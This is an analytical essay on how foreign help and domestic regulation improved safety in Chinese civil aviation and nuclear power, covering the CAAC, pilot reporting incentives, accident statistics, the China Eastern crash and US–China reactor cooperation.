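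By the time of the crash, Yang had been in charge for two years and the Aviation Cooperation Program had existed for seven months. Chinese crews had little experience with these jets, so the crash shows how new equipment can create a need for know-how even under a strict regulator. But checking for ice before take-off is a basic precaution on any aircraft.

Yang let American and other foreign investigators visit the site within hours. The investigators had experience with similar accidents elsewhere, and their presence made it harder for Chinese officials to settle on a convenient explanation. Blakey told Pasztor that the Chinese authorities had recognised early that there was no place for secrets in aviation safety.

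The crash also helped bring about an agreement with IATA. Pasztor describes China as a pioneer in letting IATA's specialists audit all its airlines and eventually release their findings. Such audits, like the Japanese inspections of Chinese farms, can teach good practice as well as check for it.

IATA's description in 2007 was more modest. All nine of its members in mainland China were on the registry of airlines that had passed its safety audit, which was a condition of membership. But IATA was still "encouraging" the CAAC to build the audit into its own oversight. Readers can also learn much less from a list of airlines that passed than they could from the auditors' findings. An airline that failed could lose its IATA membership, but that penalty did not apply to airlines outside the association.

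### Mentoring on the ARJ-21

The most hands-on American teaching concerned the ARJ-21, a regional jet China was designing and building. In March 2007 the FAA posted five certification specialists to China, three in Shanghai and two in Beijing, including a test pilot and engineers for structures, electrical systems and mechanical systems. They watched tests, commented on test plans and trained CAAC staff on the job.

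Deciding whether a new aircraft is safe takes judgement as well as rules. An experienced test pilot may see that a planned flight would miss the conditions in which a problem appears, and explain why to the person who wrote the plan. China had no long history of certifying jets, so its staff could not draw on one to learn this judgement.

China also wanted something in return for meeting American standards. China had petitioned the FAA to certify the ARJ-21, according to testimony published by the USCC, a US congressional commission on China. The *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, which the two governments signed in October 2005, let each country's aviation agency accept the other's findings in a given field once both judged their standards sufficiently equivalent. Chinese manufacturers would then face fewer duplicate tests.

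American companies also stood to gain. Several worked with China on the ARJ-21, and the Los Angeles Times' *FAA opens China office to foster cooperation* said people expected the new office to boost American aviation sales.

Recognition came slowly, and Lynch (2017), in *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation*, reports that the agencies completed procedures for airworthiness only in October 2017, twelve years after the agreement. The mentoring did not contribute to the safer flying of the 2000s, because the CAAC was still certifying the ARJ-21 in 2009. It is better evidence of how long it takes to pass on expert judgement, even when both sides want to.

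### Getting pilots to report mistakes

Inspectors see only a few flights, so a regulator relies on airline staff to report what goes wrong. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that the United States encourages pilots and technicians to report mistakes and protects them when they do. Staff in China feared punishment for reporting, and his early interviews suggest that the authorities instead punished them more heavily for staying silent. He thinks this produced equally rigorous reporting through different norms.

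Some simple arithmetic shows why that could work. A pilot who only wants to avoid punishment will report a mistake if

P < q × C

where P is the penalty for a mistake he reports, C is the penalty for one he conceals, and q is the chance that someone discovers it anyway. Suppose P is a fine of 1,000 yuan, C is 3,000 yuan and q is 20%. Silence then costs 600 yuan on average, so he keeps quiet. The American approach is to lower P to nothing. The approach Ding describes is to raise C, and at 10,000 yuan silence would cost 2,000 on average, so he reports.

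A third option is to raise q by recording every flight, which China did early. In 1997 the CAAC ordered airlines to fit quick access recorders, whose data staff can easily download after an ordinary flight. Rosenkrans (2009), in *Fairly Disciplined*, reports that more than 90% of Chinese airliners had them, and that all Chinese airlines had to run a programme to analyse the data. In the United States such programmes were voluntary, and only 20 of the 68 larger airlines had one.

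So China adopted this technique more widely than the United States did. But the CAAC let each airline decide how to use the data, and airlines used it to discipline pilots. Fan Hai-xiang, who ran flight training at Shanghai Airlines, recalled that pilots said as little as possible when his staff interviewed them about an event. The airline also punished captains for their first officers' mistakes, so captains stopped letting first officers fly, and junior pilots lost practice.

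Recorders could not replace honest reports either, because their data can show that an aircraft landed hard but not that the captain was exhausted or had misheard his colleague.

In 2003 the CAAC called on airlines to stop using the data for punishment. Fan visited several Western airlines that already used no punishment, and presented his ideas at an ICAO seminar, where the audience asked why he wanted to keep any. Shanghai Airlines tried a compromise in 2005 and adopted it fully in 2006. The table shows how the airline treated hard landings under the compromise, measured in multiples of the force of gravity (g).

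| Force on landing | Typical Chinese airline | Shanghai Airlines, if the crew reported within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.4 g | Counsels the crew | Only tracks the trend |
| 1.6 g | May fine, suspend or name the crew | Counsels the crew without naming them to their managers |
| 1.8 g | May fine, suspend or name the crew | Disciplines the crew without naming them to other pilots |
| 2.0 g | May fine, suspend or name the crew | Suspends, retrains and names the crew, and may fine them |

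Crews lost some of this protection if they stayed silent or repeated the mistake within a year. Shanghai Airlines had therefore lowered P for smaller mistakes while keeping C high, combining the American approach with the one Ding describes.

Crews filed four reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. The change in penalties is the most plausible explanation for most of the rise, because the aircraft already had recorders and pilots already knew how to describe a bad landing. This is one of the few moments in this aviation history when incentives changed sharply without much change in technical know-how.

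The figures come from the airline, though, and a new secure website made reporting easier. Many reports concerned landings that pilots wrongly suspected of exceeding a limit. Fan said that the rate of recorded exceedances did not rise as the reports multiplied, which suggests that pilots had become more candid rather than worse at flying. He did not claim that the rate fell. The programme clearly gave the airline more information, but it is harder to say whether it prevented accidents.

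The idea of punishing less came partly from abroad, but Fan had to adapt it to win acceptance in China. A programme with no punishment at all might have failed. Senior managers insisted on naming the crews responsible for the most serious events. Middle managers disliked losing a way to control their pilots, and one demanded to know who had made a mistake so that he could tell whether it was his problem. Pilots themselves accepted punishment for serious errors and objected mainly when the airline punished small ones.

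If nobody would otherwise discover a problem, q is close to zero, and even penalties for silence that make C very large will not make a pilot speak up. A mechanic who finds a page of a manual confusing, or a copilot who nearly sets the wrong altitude, leaves no trace on a recorder. Staff will report such things only if doing so is safe. China's approach probably works best for mistakes that the authorities had some chance of finding anyway.

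Fear of reporting also persisted. In his *Asterisk* interview, Yasuda mentions a pilot in his research who feared losing his job if he reported a problem with a landing. The CAAC's Fang Jun acknowledged to Rosenkrans that some airlines were still using flight data mainly to punish pilots, more than five years after the call to stop. *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches* (Thomas, 2022) reports that in May 2022, after a deadly China Eastern crash, the CAAC urged frontline workers to "dare" to be whistleblowers. Some airlines have since done more to protect staff. Xiamen Airlines, for example, anonymises all reports when it analyses them, according to IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice*.

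Nearly the whole Chinese fleet got the recorders, but the norms that make them useful spread one airline at a time. Before those norms arrived, the recorders did some harm. Anyone exporting a safety technique should therefore ask who will see the results and what those people can do to the person who produced them.

### The cancelled course

A dispute over legal liability briefly interrupted American help. In 2008 the US State and Justice Departments began requiring recipients of FAA technical assistance to agree to defend the US government against resulting claims and cover its costs. That March, China had also moved the CAAC, until then an independent ministry, under a new Ministry of Transport, and the FAA wanted confirmation that the CAAC could still sign agreements.

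The Americans asked in March 2009 and got no answer. In May the FAA warned that it would cancel the fourth executive course unless China accepted the new terms by the end of June. China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the transport ministry, which did not reply in time, and on 7 July the FAA cancelled a workshop planned for August. The CAAC explained in September that changing the 1986 agreement would require approval from the Foreign Ministry and the State Council, which could take several years. The two agencies signed an annex with agreed liability terms in May 2010.

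The interruption shows very little about how losing this help affected Chinese aviation safety. It is useful as a test in one respect, because the help stopped for legal reasons and not because safety had changed. But the FAA cancelled one management course, and nobody would expect that to cause a crash within ten months. Boeing and Airbus had their own training programmes in China, and the Trade and Development Agency funded a study of Beijing's airspace in September 2009. Both governments were also trying to restore full cooperation, so Chinese officials had no reason to plan for its end.

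Two events make the test even harder to interpret. The CAAC's demotion changed the regulator's standing just before the help stopped, and the FAA decided in September 2008 to reassign its aircraft certification staff in China, before the liability dispute reached a crisis.

The two sides avoided the problem for the ARJ-21 in 2009 by signing an annex without a liability clause. The annex let the FAA evaluate how the CAAC was certifying the jet. China may have cared more about approval for an aircraft it hoped to sell than about a management course. But confusion over which ministry was responsible could explain the slow replies just as well.

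### A strong regulator or borrowed rules?

Voss credited China's record to an autonomous regulator with the authority and resources to act. He admired Yang for limiting growth when other countries let their technical expertise erode. His foundation was not impartial, since it and Boeing had jointly given Yang a lifetime achievement award the year before.

The word "autonomous" also needs some qualification. Yasuda says that authoritarian systems have no notion of an independent regulator, because politics always comes first. Yang could stand up to airlines because the Party leadership, which could have removed him, wanted him to. Although he was independent of the companies he regulated, he was not independent of the government, which owned the largest of them.

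The rival view is that foreign rules and expertise deserve more credit. Transportation Today's *FAA, China recognize each other's regulation systems* states that the CAAC has adopted most of the FAA's regulations since 2005. Boeing and the FAA had been helping to rewrite Chinese rules since the 1990s. On this view, a strict regulator was useful because it had good rules to enforce and did not have to learn them from crashes in China.

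The dates do not establish why safety improved. American and Chinese reviewers found in 1997, five years before the Busan crash, that the CAAC met international oversight standards, so adequate rules on paper were not enough to prevent accidents. But if China adopted most American regulations only after 2005, it did much of its borrowing after the accident-free run had begun. Newer aircraft probably helped as well. IATA put the average age of China's fleet at 6.3 years in 2007, compared with 12 years worldwide.

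Praise for the CAAC could also exceed what the regulator did in practice. When the CAAC received an award from the Flight Safety Foundation, the Foundation's *Civil Aviation Administration of China Recognized for Safety Efforts* (2009) credited it with moving the industry from checking compliance towards judging performance. Judging performance requires data, but Rosenkrans reported the same year that the CAAC's headquarters, unlike the FAA, did not collect the airlines' combined flight data or look for trends in it.

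Ma Tao, China's representative at ICAO, thought that a country needed both a strong central agency and well-trained people who could adapt the rules to local conditions. China gained both after 2002, and the stronger agency helped bring in the training. Yang negotiated the American programme, admitted the investigators at Baotou and worked with IATA, while his orders gave airlines a reason to use what the foreigners taught. A weaker head of the CAAC might have received less help and made less use of it, so the credit for these years cannot be split between the regulator and the foreign help.

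## The accident figures, and Chinese aviation since 2010

Accident rates show roughly how much safer Chinese aviation became, and how much of the improvement also happened in other countries. They also make it possible to test a claim Pasztor reported in 2007, that Chinese airlines had recently had lower fatal-accident rates than American and European ones.

### Who counts what

Accident rates depend heavily on definitions. ICAO counted 4 fatal accidents worldwide in 2025, down from 10 in 2024, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. But IATA's *国际航协发布 2025 年全球商业航空安全报告* (2026) gives 8 for 2025, up from 7. ICAO includes only scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg, according to its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. A twofold difference between two countries may therefore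 not reflect a difference in safety if different organisations counted the accidents.

The CAAC publishes a ten-year average rate for what it calls major accidents, a category that may not match ICAO's or IATA's. For the decade to 2015, the rate was 0.018 per million flight hours, against a world average of 0.24, according to China News Service's *民航局:2015年发生通用航空事故9起 死亡12人* (2016). For the decade to 2024, CAAC's *2024 年民航行业发展统计公报* (2025) gives a rate of 0.024 per million departures.

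The accident rate per flight hour roughly halved because Chinese airlines flew about twice as much, though the change of unit makes it look as if flying became more dangerous. The older rate is 0.018 per million hours, and the newer one is 0.024 per million departures. Chinese flights averaged about 2.6 hours in 2024, so the newer rate is about 0.009 per million hours. Each rate corresponds to one major accident in ten years, since 1 ÷ 0.018 is about 56 million hours and 1 ÷ 0.024 is about 42 million departures.

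In the United States, a White House commission set a goal in 1997 of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% in ten years. The rate fell from one in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, averaged over three years because crashes are so sporadic (Arkansas Online, 2007). U.S. airlines had 26 accidents that killed passengers on scheduled flights from 1990 to 2011 (Oster, Strong and Zorn, *Analyzing aviation safety*, 2013). In January 2025, a regional jet and a military helicopter collided, killing 67 people (Airbus, *Traffic and Accidents in 2025*).

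| Country and period | Rate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1990s | About 1.4 per million hours | Fatal crashes (rough estimate, explained below) | Pasztor, Zhang and CAAC |
| China, November 2004 to October 2007 | None in 8.5 million hours | Jetliner crashes | Pasztor |
| China, 2006–2015 | 0.018 per million hours | Major accidents | China News Service |
| China, 2015–2024 | 0.024 per million departures | Major accidents | CAAC |
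| United States, 1997 | Just over 0.5 per million departures | Fatal accidents | Arkansas Online |
| United States, 2007 | 0.22 per million departures | Fatal accidents | Arkansas Online |
| World, 2012–2016 | 0.29 per million flights | Fatal accidents | IATA |
| World, 2021–2025 | 0.18 per million flights | Fatal accidents | IATA |

### Was China safer than the United States in 2007?

The claim rested on almost three years without a Chinese jetliner crash. Chinese airlines had flown more than 8.5 million hours since the last one, at Baotou in November 2004. Pasztor wrote that this was statistically the best safety performance in the world over that period.

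Suppose accidents happen independently, at a true rate of r per million hours. The chance of having none in 8.5 million hours is then

e^(−8.5 × r)

This chance is 5% when 8.5 × r is about 3, so r is about 3 ÷ 8.5, or 0.35. At any higher rate, a run this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The run is good evidence that the Chinese rate was below 0.35 per million hours, but it doesn't show how far below.

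We can estimate a comparable rate for the 1990s. Pasztor mentions nearly a dozen deadly crashes after pilots broke basic rules, for instance by flying into violent storms. Zhang's passenger numbers and growth rates imply that Chinese airlines carried about 420 million people in the decade. In 2024 they carried about 53 passengers for every hour flown. If the ratio was similar in the 1990s, they flew about 8 million hours, which gives about 1.4 fatal crashes per million hours.

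Chinese airlines flew roughly as much in the three years after Baotou as in the whole of the 1990s. They had nearly a dozen deadly accidents in the 1990s and none in those three years. If the accident rate had not changed, the chance of three years without a deadly accident would have been less than one in 100,000. This estimate is crude, because aircraft in the 1990s may have carried fewer people per hour flown, which would mean more hours and a lower accident rate. But even if the true rate was half as high, the chance was only about one in 360, so luck is a very poor explanation for the improvement.

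The comparison with the United States is much weaker. At 2.6 hours per flight, the limit of 0.35 per million hours is about 0.9 per million departures, four times the American rate of 0.22. Airlines exactly as safe as American ones would average about 0.7 fatal accidents in those 8.5 million hours and have almost an even chance of none. Chinese airlines had a better record than American airlines over the period, but the period was far too short to show that they were safer.

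The run also began the day after a crash, so counting from then makes the safety record look better than it should. If the count includes that crash, at Baotou, the 3 in the calculation becomes about 4.7, and the limit rises to about 0.56 per million hours. That is still well below the 1990s rate, but it gives even less support to the claim about the United States.

China's later record makes the claim more plausible. With one major accident in the 56 million hours to 2015, the upper limit on its accident rate falls to about 0.085 per million hours, or roughly 0.22 per million departures, which is the American rate of 2007. With one in the 42 million departures to 2024, the limit falls to 0.11 per million departures. By then China was probably safer than the United States had been in 2007, provided that the CAAC's major accidents are close enough to American fatal accidents. This doesn't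 show that China is safer than the United States is today, because the American rate may have fallen too.

### How much of the improvement happened elsewhere too?

According to Pasztor, Boeing calculated that Chinese airlines' overall accident rate improved roughly tenfold between the mid-1990s and 2007. The crash-free run is consistent with this, but by itself it supports only about a fourfold improvement (1.4 ÷ 0.35). Boeing may have had better evidence, because overall accident rates normally include nonfatal accidents, which are more common than fatal ones. However, Boeing also had a commercial interest in the airlines' reputation, since it sold them aircraft.

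Flying became safer in most of the world over the same period. According to Arkansas Online, William Voss of the Flight Safety Foundation calculated that there would have been 30 major accidents worldwide in 2006 if the 1996 accident rate had continued. There were 11, so the world rate improved by a factor of about 2.7. If Boeing's tenfold figure is right, China improved about 3.7 times as much as the world did. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different definitions and slightly different years, but worldwide progress seems to explain a good part of China's improvement, though far from all of it.

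Worldwide progress also did not reach every country. Pasztor notes that fatality rates got worse in Africa and parts of the former Soviet Union while China's improved. Airlines in those regions could in principle have bought the same aircraft and read the same manuals, so a country did not become safer just because better technology existed.

Subtracting the world's improvement may also remove some of the effect of American teaching. Arkansas Online attributes part of the worldwide gain to airlines that looked for small problems in data from ordinary flights. US Airways, for example, found that many of its planes were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too high and too fast. The FAA changed the approach procedure, though no crash had prompted it. China had its own recorder programme, so if the technique helped, it would have helped in both countries. A comparison with the world average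 would then hide its benefit in China.

### Newer aircraft, better warnings and fewer airlines

Retiring Soviet-built aircraft probably explains only part of China's improvement in safety. Soviet-built aircraft crashed at Nanjing in 1992 and Xi'an in 1994, but Western companies built the aircraft that crashed at Guilin, Busan and Baotou. If Soviet-built aircraft accounted for two in every five crashes, as they do among these, retiring them would have cut the crash rate by at most 40%, whereas a tenfold improvement is a cut of 90%. Five crashes are too small a sample to establish that share, and we would need to know how many flights each type made to say how dangerous it was. But retiring Soviet-built aircraft could not have prevented the crashes in which pilots flew Boeings into hillsides.

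Better warning systems could have done that. Oster and colleagues write that ground proximity warnings nearly eliminated crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, at least for aircraft that carry them. The newer systems compare an aircraft's satellite position with a database of mountains and buildings. *Return of the Killers* (Burin, 2006) reports that 2004 was the first year in which no commercial jet anywhere had such a crash. Five did in 2005, none of them Chinese airliners.

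These systems probably prevented some accidents in China, but they warn about terrain and would have done little to prevent the accidents at Xi'an, where autopilot connections were crossed, or Baotou, where there was ice on the wings. They also depend on the crew responding. Pilots at Reno, Nevada, heard so many false alarms that safety experts worried they would start to ignore the warnings.

The effect of consolidation is harder to separate from that of regulation, because the government merged airlines around the three largest carriers in the same year that Yang took over. Consolidation may have helped. Oster and colleagues cite research showing that new American airlines in the early 1990s had worse safety records than established ones. That research also supports Yang's decision to restrict new entrants.

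Having few airlines may have made the CAAC's job easier at first, but China's good safety record continued after the number grew. China had 54 airlines in 2015 and 66 in 2024, 27 of them privately controlled. The three big groups still flew 64% of the flying hours in 2024, but other companies flew about 5 million hours that year, more than all Chinese airlines flew in a year in the mid-2000s.

None of these alternatives seems large enough to explain a tenfold improvement on its own, though together they could explain much of it. They also overlap with the two main explanations. For example, the CAAC helped decide how many airlines there were.

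### China, India and South Korea

The statistician Arnold Barnett used data from 2000 to 2007 to calculate the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. Oster and colleagues report that the risk was 1 in 14 million in the richest countries, including the United States, and 1 in 2 million in what he called advancing nations, including China, India and South Korea. This is another reason to doubt that China had overtaken the United States by 2007, although Barnett's period includes the crashes at Busan, Dalian and Baotou, and he gave no separate figure for China.

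Because of that grouping, we cannot tell from his figures whether China did better than India or South Korea. According to Pasztor, developing countries with too many planes, too few pilots and inadequate airports envied China. The FAA wanted to use China as a model for India, which suggests it thought some of the CAAC's practices would work under a very different government, but the FAA's interest is not evidence that they did work in India.

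### Yichun and the 737 MAX

In August 2010 a Henan Airlines jet crashed at Yichun, in north-eastern China, ending the run without a major accident that began after the Baotou crash. The CAAC started a new count on 25 August, which reached 36.72 million flight hours by the end of 2015, according to China News Service. That was more than four times the total that had impressed foreigners in 2007.

By then China relied less on American teaching. Even in 2007, American regulators were visiting China to see how it used satellite navigation at difficult airports and how the United States could do the same. By the end of 2024, 35 Chinese airports in complex terrain had procedures for satellite-guided approaches, according to CAAC.

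Serious incidents on Chinese airlines also became rarer, at least by the CAAC's own figures, falling from about 0.01 per 10,000 flight hours in 2015 to 0.0029 in 2024. Airlines can hide incidents more easily than crashes. But if safe flying had depended on steady American advice, both measures should have started to get worse, and neither did.

In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the CAAC grounded the aircraft while the FAA, its former teacher, still allowed it to fly. This shows that Chinese officials were willing to go against the FAA's judgement on an American aircraft, and to make Chinese airlines bear the cost. It is weaker evidence of technical skill, because a regulator does not need to understand an aircraft's software to ground it after two crashes in five months. The United States and China were also in a trade dispute at the time, which may have made the decision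 easier.

### The China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. It was China's deadliest air disaster in decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is separate from the FAA, joined the investigation because American companies had made the aircraft and its engines. Its laboratory in Washington recovered data from the damaged recorders.

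The NTSB released its findings in early May 2026 in response to a freedom of information request. AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off ahead of deadly* (2026) reports that the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" at the same moment, while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental knock is very unlikely to move one. According to Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*, the NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash.

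Someone in the cockpit therefore probably cut off the fuel deliberately, though it is not clear who or why. Before the flight data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, the control wheel moved back and forth repeatedly. Former investigator Jeff Guzzetti told the Associated Press that this looked as if one person was trying to counter another, but that it was not conclusive, according to WTOP News' *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026).

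The cockpit voice recorder kept working on battery power, so its audio could explain much about the crash. The NTSB recovered the audio, gave the files to China and kept no copy, according to *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing.

If a pilot did crash the aircraft on purpose, the crash, like the arson at Dalian, is poor evidence that Chinese airlines had forgotten what they learned or that the CAAC had stopped enforcing its rules. A German airline had a similar disaster in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot flew an Airbus into a mountain.

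### The missing report

Under international standards, investigators should try to publish a final report within about a year, and issue an update on each anniversary if they cannot. More than four years after the crash, the CAAC has not published a final report. In March 2026 it issued no anniversary update for the second year in a row, AsiaOne reports.

When a member of the public asked for an explanation, the CAAC replied in May 2025 that releasing an interim report could "endanger national security and societal stability". Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) also gives national security as the reason for withholding the final report. The CAAC did not say that it needed more time, though complex investigations often take longer than a year (American Courant, 2026).

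Yang was much more open at Baotou. Lack of know-how cannot explain the change, because investigators had the flight data and the cockpit audio, and the CAAC knows how to write an accident report. A more likely explanation is that openness had become less attractive. In 2004 China was trying to convince foreigners that its airlines were safe. By 2022 it had a reputation to protect, and openness could embarrass a major state-owned airline. This is an inference from the timing, since the CAAC has not explained what danger it has in mind.

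India, which the FAA had hoped would learn from China, was more open about a similar finding. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. About a month later, India's investigators disclosed in a preliminary report that both fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" seconds after take-off, according to OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off before Air India Boeing* (2025). The public waited four years for the same kind of information about China's crash, and then got it from an American agency. India had not published its final report by May 2026 either, as Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) notes, but that was only eleven months after the crash.

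The CAAC can act on findings it keeps secret, and Chinese airlines may already have changed how they monitor their pilots, so secrecy does not necessarily make flying in China more dangerous straight away. But airlines elsewhere cannot learn from a report they have not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the CAAC drew the right conclusions. The loss is greatest if the cause was a pilot's mental health. Pilots in many countries hide such problems for fear of losing their licences, WTOP News reports. Punishing silence more heavily would probably do little to change that, as with other problems that leave no trace.

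## Nuclear power plants: foreign reactors, a national regulator and peer review

Chinese airlines could buy finished aircraft and learn to fly them, but China's nuclear companies wanted to build reactors as well as run them. So they asked foreign suppliers for designs, manuals and training along with the equipment. Much of the safety know-how that reached Chinese plants therefore came with purchases from several countries.

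### Foreign designs and the practice that came with them

According to testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), the Chinese government gave the job of developing nuclear power to the organisations that had produced its nuclear weapons. Their staff knew nuclear engineering but had not run a commercial power station before.

According to *The United States and China* (Nakano, 2013), the Chinese government approved the country's first nuclear power plant in 1982 and imported French technology for another, at Daya Bay, later that decade. Chinese engineers upgraded the French design into the CPR-1000, but the French supplier kept the intellectual property rights. China also drew on Canadian and Russian designs.

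Building many copies of one design is safer in some ways, because staff can move between plants and operators who learn of a fault at one plant can look for it at the others. But the CPR-1000 was an old design. Just before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, about half of the reactors China was building had older designs. Carnegie Endowment (2010) reported that utility executives expected China to put its resources into copies of the CPR-1000 until 2020, leaving less for the AP1000, a newer American reactor.

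Westinghouse, an American company under Japanese ownership, sold China four AP1000 reactors in 2007, for sites at Sanmen and Haiyang. If an older reactor loses power, pumps have to keep its fuel cool, and the operators may have to make the right decisions under great pressure. The AP1000 relies on gravity and natural convection instead, so its operators have less to do in an emergency.

This passive cooling made the reactor safer and was one of the reasons China chose it. Westinghouse could not sell the safety feature without sharing valuable technology, and it handed over more than 75,000 documents under the transfer agreement.

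The company also built full control-room simulators at both sites. Seventy people had trained at Sanmen by 2013, and they had to pass examinations set by China's nuclear safety regulator before operating a reactor. Exelon, an American power company, taught about 200 managers and operators from the plants of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC). Instructors who have run a plant can also pass on tacit knowledge, such as how an experienced crew judges that something looks wrong and a job should stop.

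### American teachers for the regulator

American regulators began working with China long before American companies sold it reactors. In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, signed a safety protocol with China's State Science and Technology Commission. China's nuclear safety regulator later took over the State Commission's role. Yanliang Pan, who is working with Hecker and another colleague on a history of the civilian cooperation, says the Americans helped China build its capacity to regulate nuclear safety almost from scratch.

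By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the NRC and American laboratories. Pan reports that they applied American practices when they returned to senior posts at home. The NRC's *Meeting Minutes of the March 16, 2010, Meeting* (2010) record that the agency had hosted 27 Chinese regulators for extended training by then. That is few for three decades, but the Chinese regulator then had only about 340 staff, including its technical centre.

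China also borrowed American rules. According to an article published by the Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, China's nuclear safety regulations are a "carbon copy" of American standards.

But China did not copy the NRC's independence. In Brookings' seminar transcript *U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation* (2010), the NRC's John Tappert said that its commissioners serve fixed, staggered terms and do not answer to any cabinet member. China's regulator was a division of the environment ministry. Nakano writes that it could report directly to the State Council but did not control its own budget or select its inspectors. It also lacked the research capacity to verify the safety of the reactor designs China was buying.

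### What the AP1000 taught each side

In December 2006 the two governments signed a memorandum on the AP1000 purchase, and the next day China's regulator asked the NRC for help. According to *Proposed Plan for Cooperation with China on the AP1000* (Lee, 2007), an NRC staff paper, the regulator wanted comments on its safety evaluations, on-the-job training in the United States, seminars in China, and American experts to join its inspections of component factories. It offered to pay the travel and living costs of the Americans who came to teach.

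Helping China benefited the NRC too, although the agency's own history of its foreign assistance acknowledges that such work usually brings it no direct, tangible benefit. The United States had started almost no new reactors since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Tappert said many NRC staff had not been born then. Sanmen was two to three years ahead of the first American AP1000s, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, so NRC inspectors could practise on Chinese construction. Lee expected the NRC to gain most from joint factory inspections, because some of the factories would also supply American plants. The plan needed only about four and a half full-time staff from the NRC's office for new reactors, and they would spend most of their time on technical questions the NRC had to answer anyway.

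Chinese regulators spent six months at a time with the NRC. In 2011 and 2012, the NRC sent two inspectors to China for three months and a technical reviewer for one month.

The NRC had certified the original AP1000 design but did not approve an amended version until the end of 2011, more than two years after construction began at Sanmen. In March 2010 NRC officials also briefed the Chinese on a problem with the reactor's shield wall. A company trying to sell more reactors has less reason than a regulator to volunteer such information.

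Tappert said China's regulator was reviewing the design independently but drawing on the NRC's work. That was sensible for a small agency, though it made the Chinese review more likely to repeat any NRC mistakes. China also copied into its licences the American list of tests that a finished plant must pass to prove it matches its approved design. Tappert said it was not clear how Chinese regulators would apply the tests.

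Pan says Chinese experience informed the Vogtle project, but its two reactors were still finished late, in 2024, and tens of billions of dollars over budget. The Chinese projects ran late too. The first reactor at Sanmen started in 2018. Nakano had expected it to start in 2014, and by April of that year the trade journalist Will Dalrymple was reporting a date of 2015.

### The halt after Fukushima

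In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within a week the Chinese government ordered safety inspections of China's 11 operating reactors and the 26 under construction. It also stopped approving new reactors and held back four approved ones that were due to start construction that year. The halt lasted 19 months, until October 2012, but work continued on the 26 reactors already under construction.

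The inspectors found that most plants met Chinese rules and international standards, but that some had no guidelines for managing a severe accident. The government demanded improvements in 16 areas by 2015, mainly to emergency backup systems and to protection against floods and earthquakes. Its new safety plan recommended spending about 80 billion yuan ($13 billion), and it required new reactors to meet latest-generation standards. Officials had talked of up to 86 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 but settled on 58.

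China's response to Fukushima is one of the clearest cases of incentives changing before know-how did. In the week after the accident, Chinese engineers learned little about reactors, but their government became much more afraid of an accident at home. Some Chinese plants had not adopted any guidelines for severe accidents, even though such guidelines existed abroad and the NRC had been working with China for thirty years.

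Still, Fukushima taught engineers everywhere that a single flood can disable a plant's backup generators together. Suppose each of two generators fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a flood can disable both at once, the risk of losing them depends mostly on how likely the flood is. In probabilistic safety assessment, engineers list such chains of failures and estimate the likelihood of each. The Chinese inspection report named this method as an area for improvement, and American laboratory staff were already running workshops on it for Chinese engineers.

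China also expanded its regulator. After the accident, a Chinese expert told Dialogue Earth that France and Japan each had about 2,000 regulatory staff for some 50 reactors, while China had 300 for 37 reactors running or under construction. The government had authorised an increase to 1,000 by 2012, and Nakano's figures show that the staff reached about 1,016. Only the Chinese government could make this increase, although American training could have made the original 300 staff more skilful.

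In 2013 China still had no law covering the safe operation of nuclear plants, only regulations and a 2003 statute on radioactive pollution. In September 2017 the legislature passed a Nuclear Safety Law, which makes the operator fully responsible for a plant's safety and requires the authorities and operators to publish safety information. *Nuclear Safety in China*, a government white paper carried by China Daily, says the state publishes the safety status of nuclear facilities, radiation data and annual reports. This is an improvement on 2011, when Dialogue Earth's interviewee blamed public fear of nuclear power mainly on operators and officials who told people too little. But the white paper is the government's own account, and a plant's published safety status need not include visiting experts' opinions of its managers.

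### Operators who inspect one another

Companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. For a peer review, the association sends a team of experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team spends two or three weeks watching control-room crews and maintenance workers, interviewing staff and comparing what it finds with the association's standards. It then tells the plant's managers what to improve, and reviewers return later to check progress. The association cannot fine a plant or take away its licence, and it keeps its review reports confidential.

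The International Atomic Energy Agency runs similar three-week reviews at a government's request. China received 11 between 1983 and 2012, plus eight follow-up visits. By 2013 each Chinese nuclear plant generally had one outside safety review a year. The agency, the operators' association or China's own industry association carried out each review, so some involved no foreign organisation.

Ding's hypothesis, which he described to Schmidt Sciences, is that operators do this because they share a reputation. If one operator's accident makes the public distrust all of them, the safest operators have a strong reason to help the weakest, including those in emerging economies. He also thinks that private criticism can work better than public criticism in such industries. An operator with a poor safety record may refuse to submit its data if the public will see its ranking, but agree if only its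 peers will.

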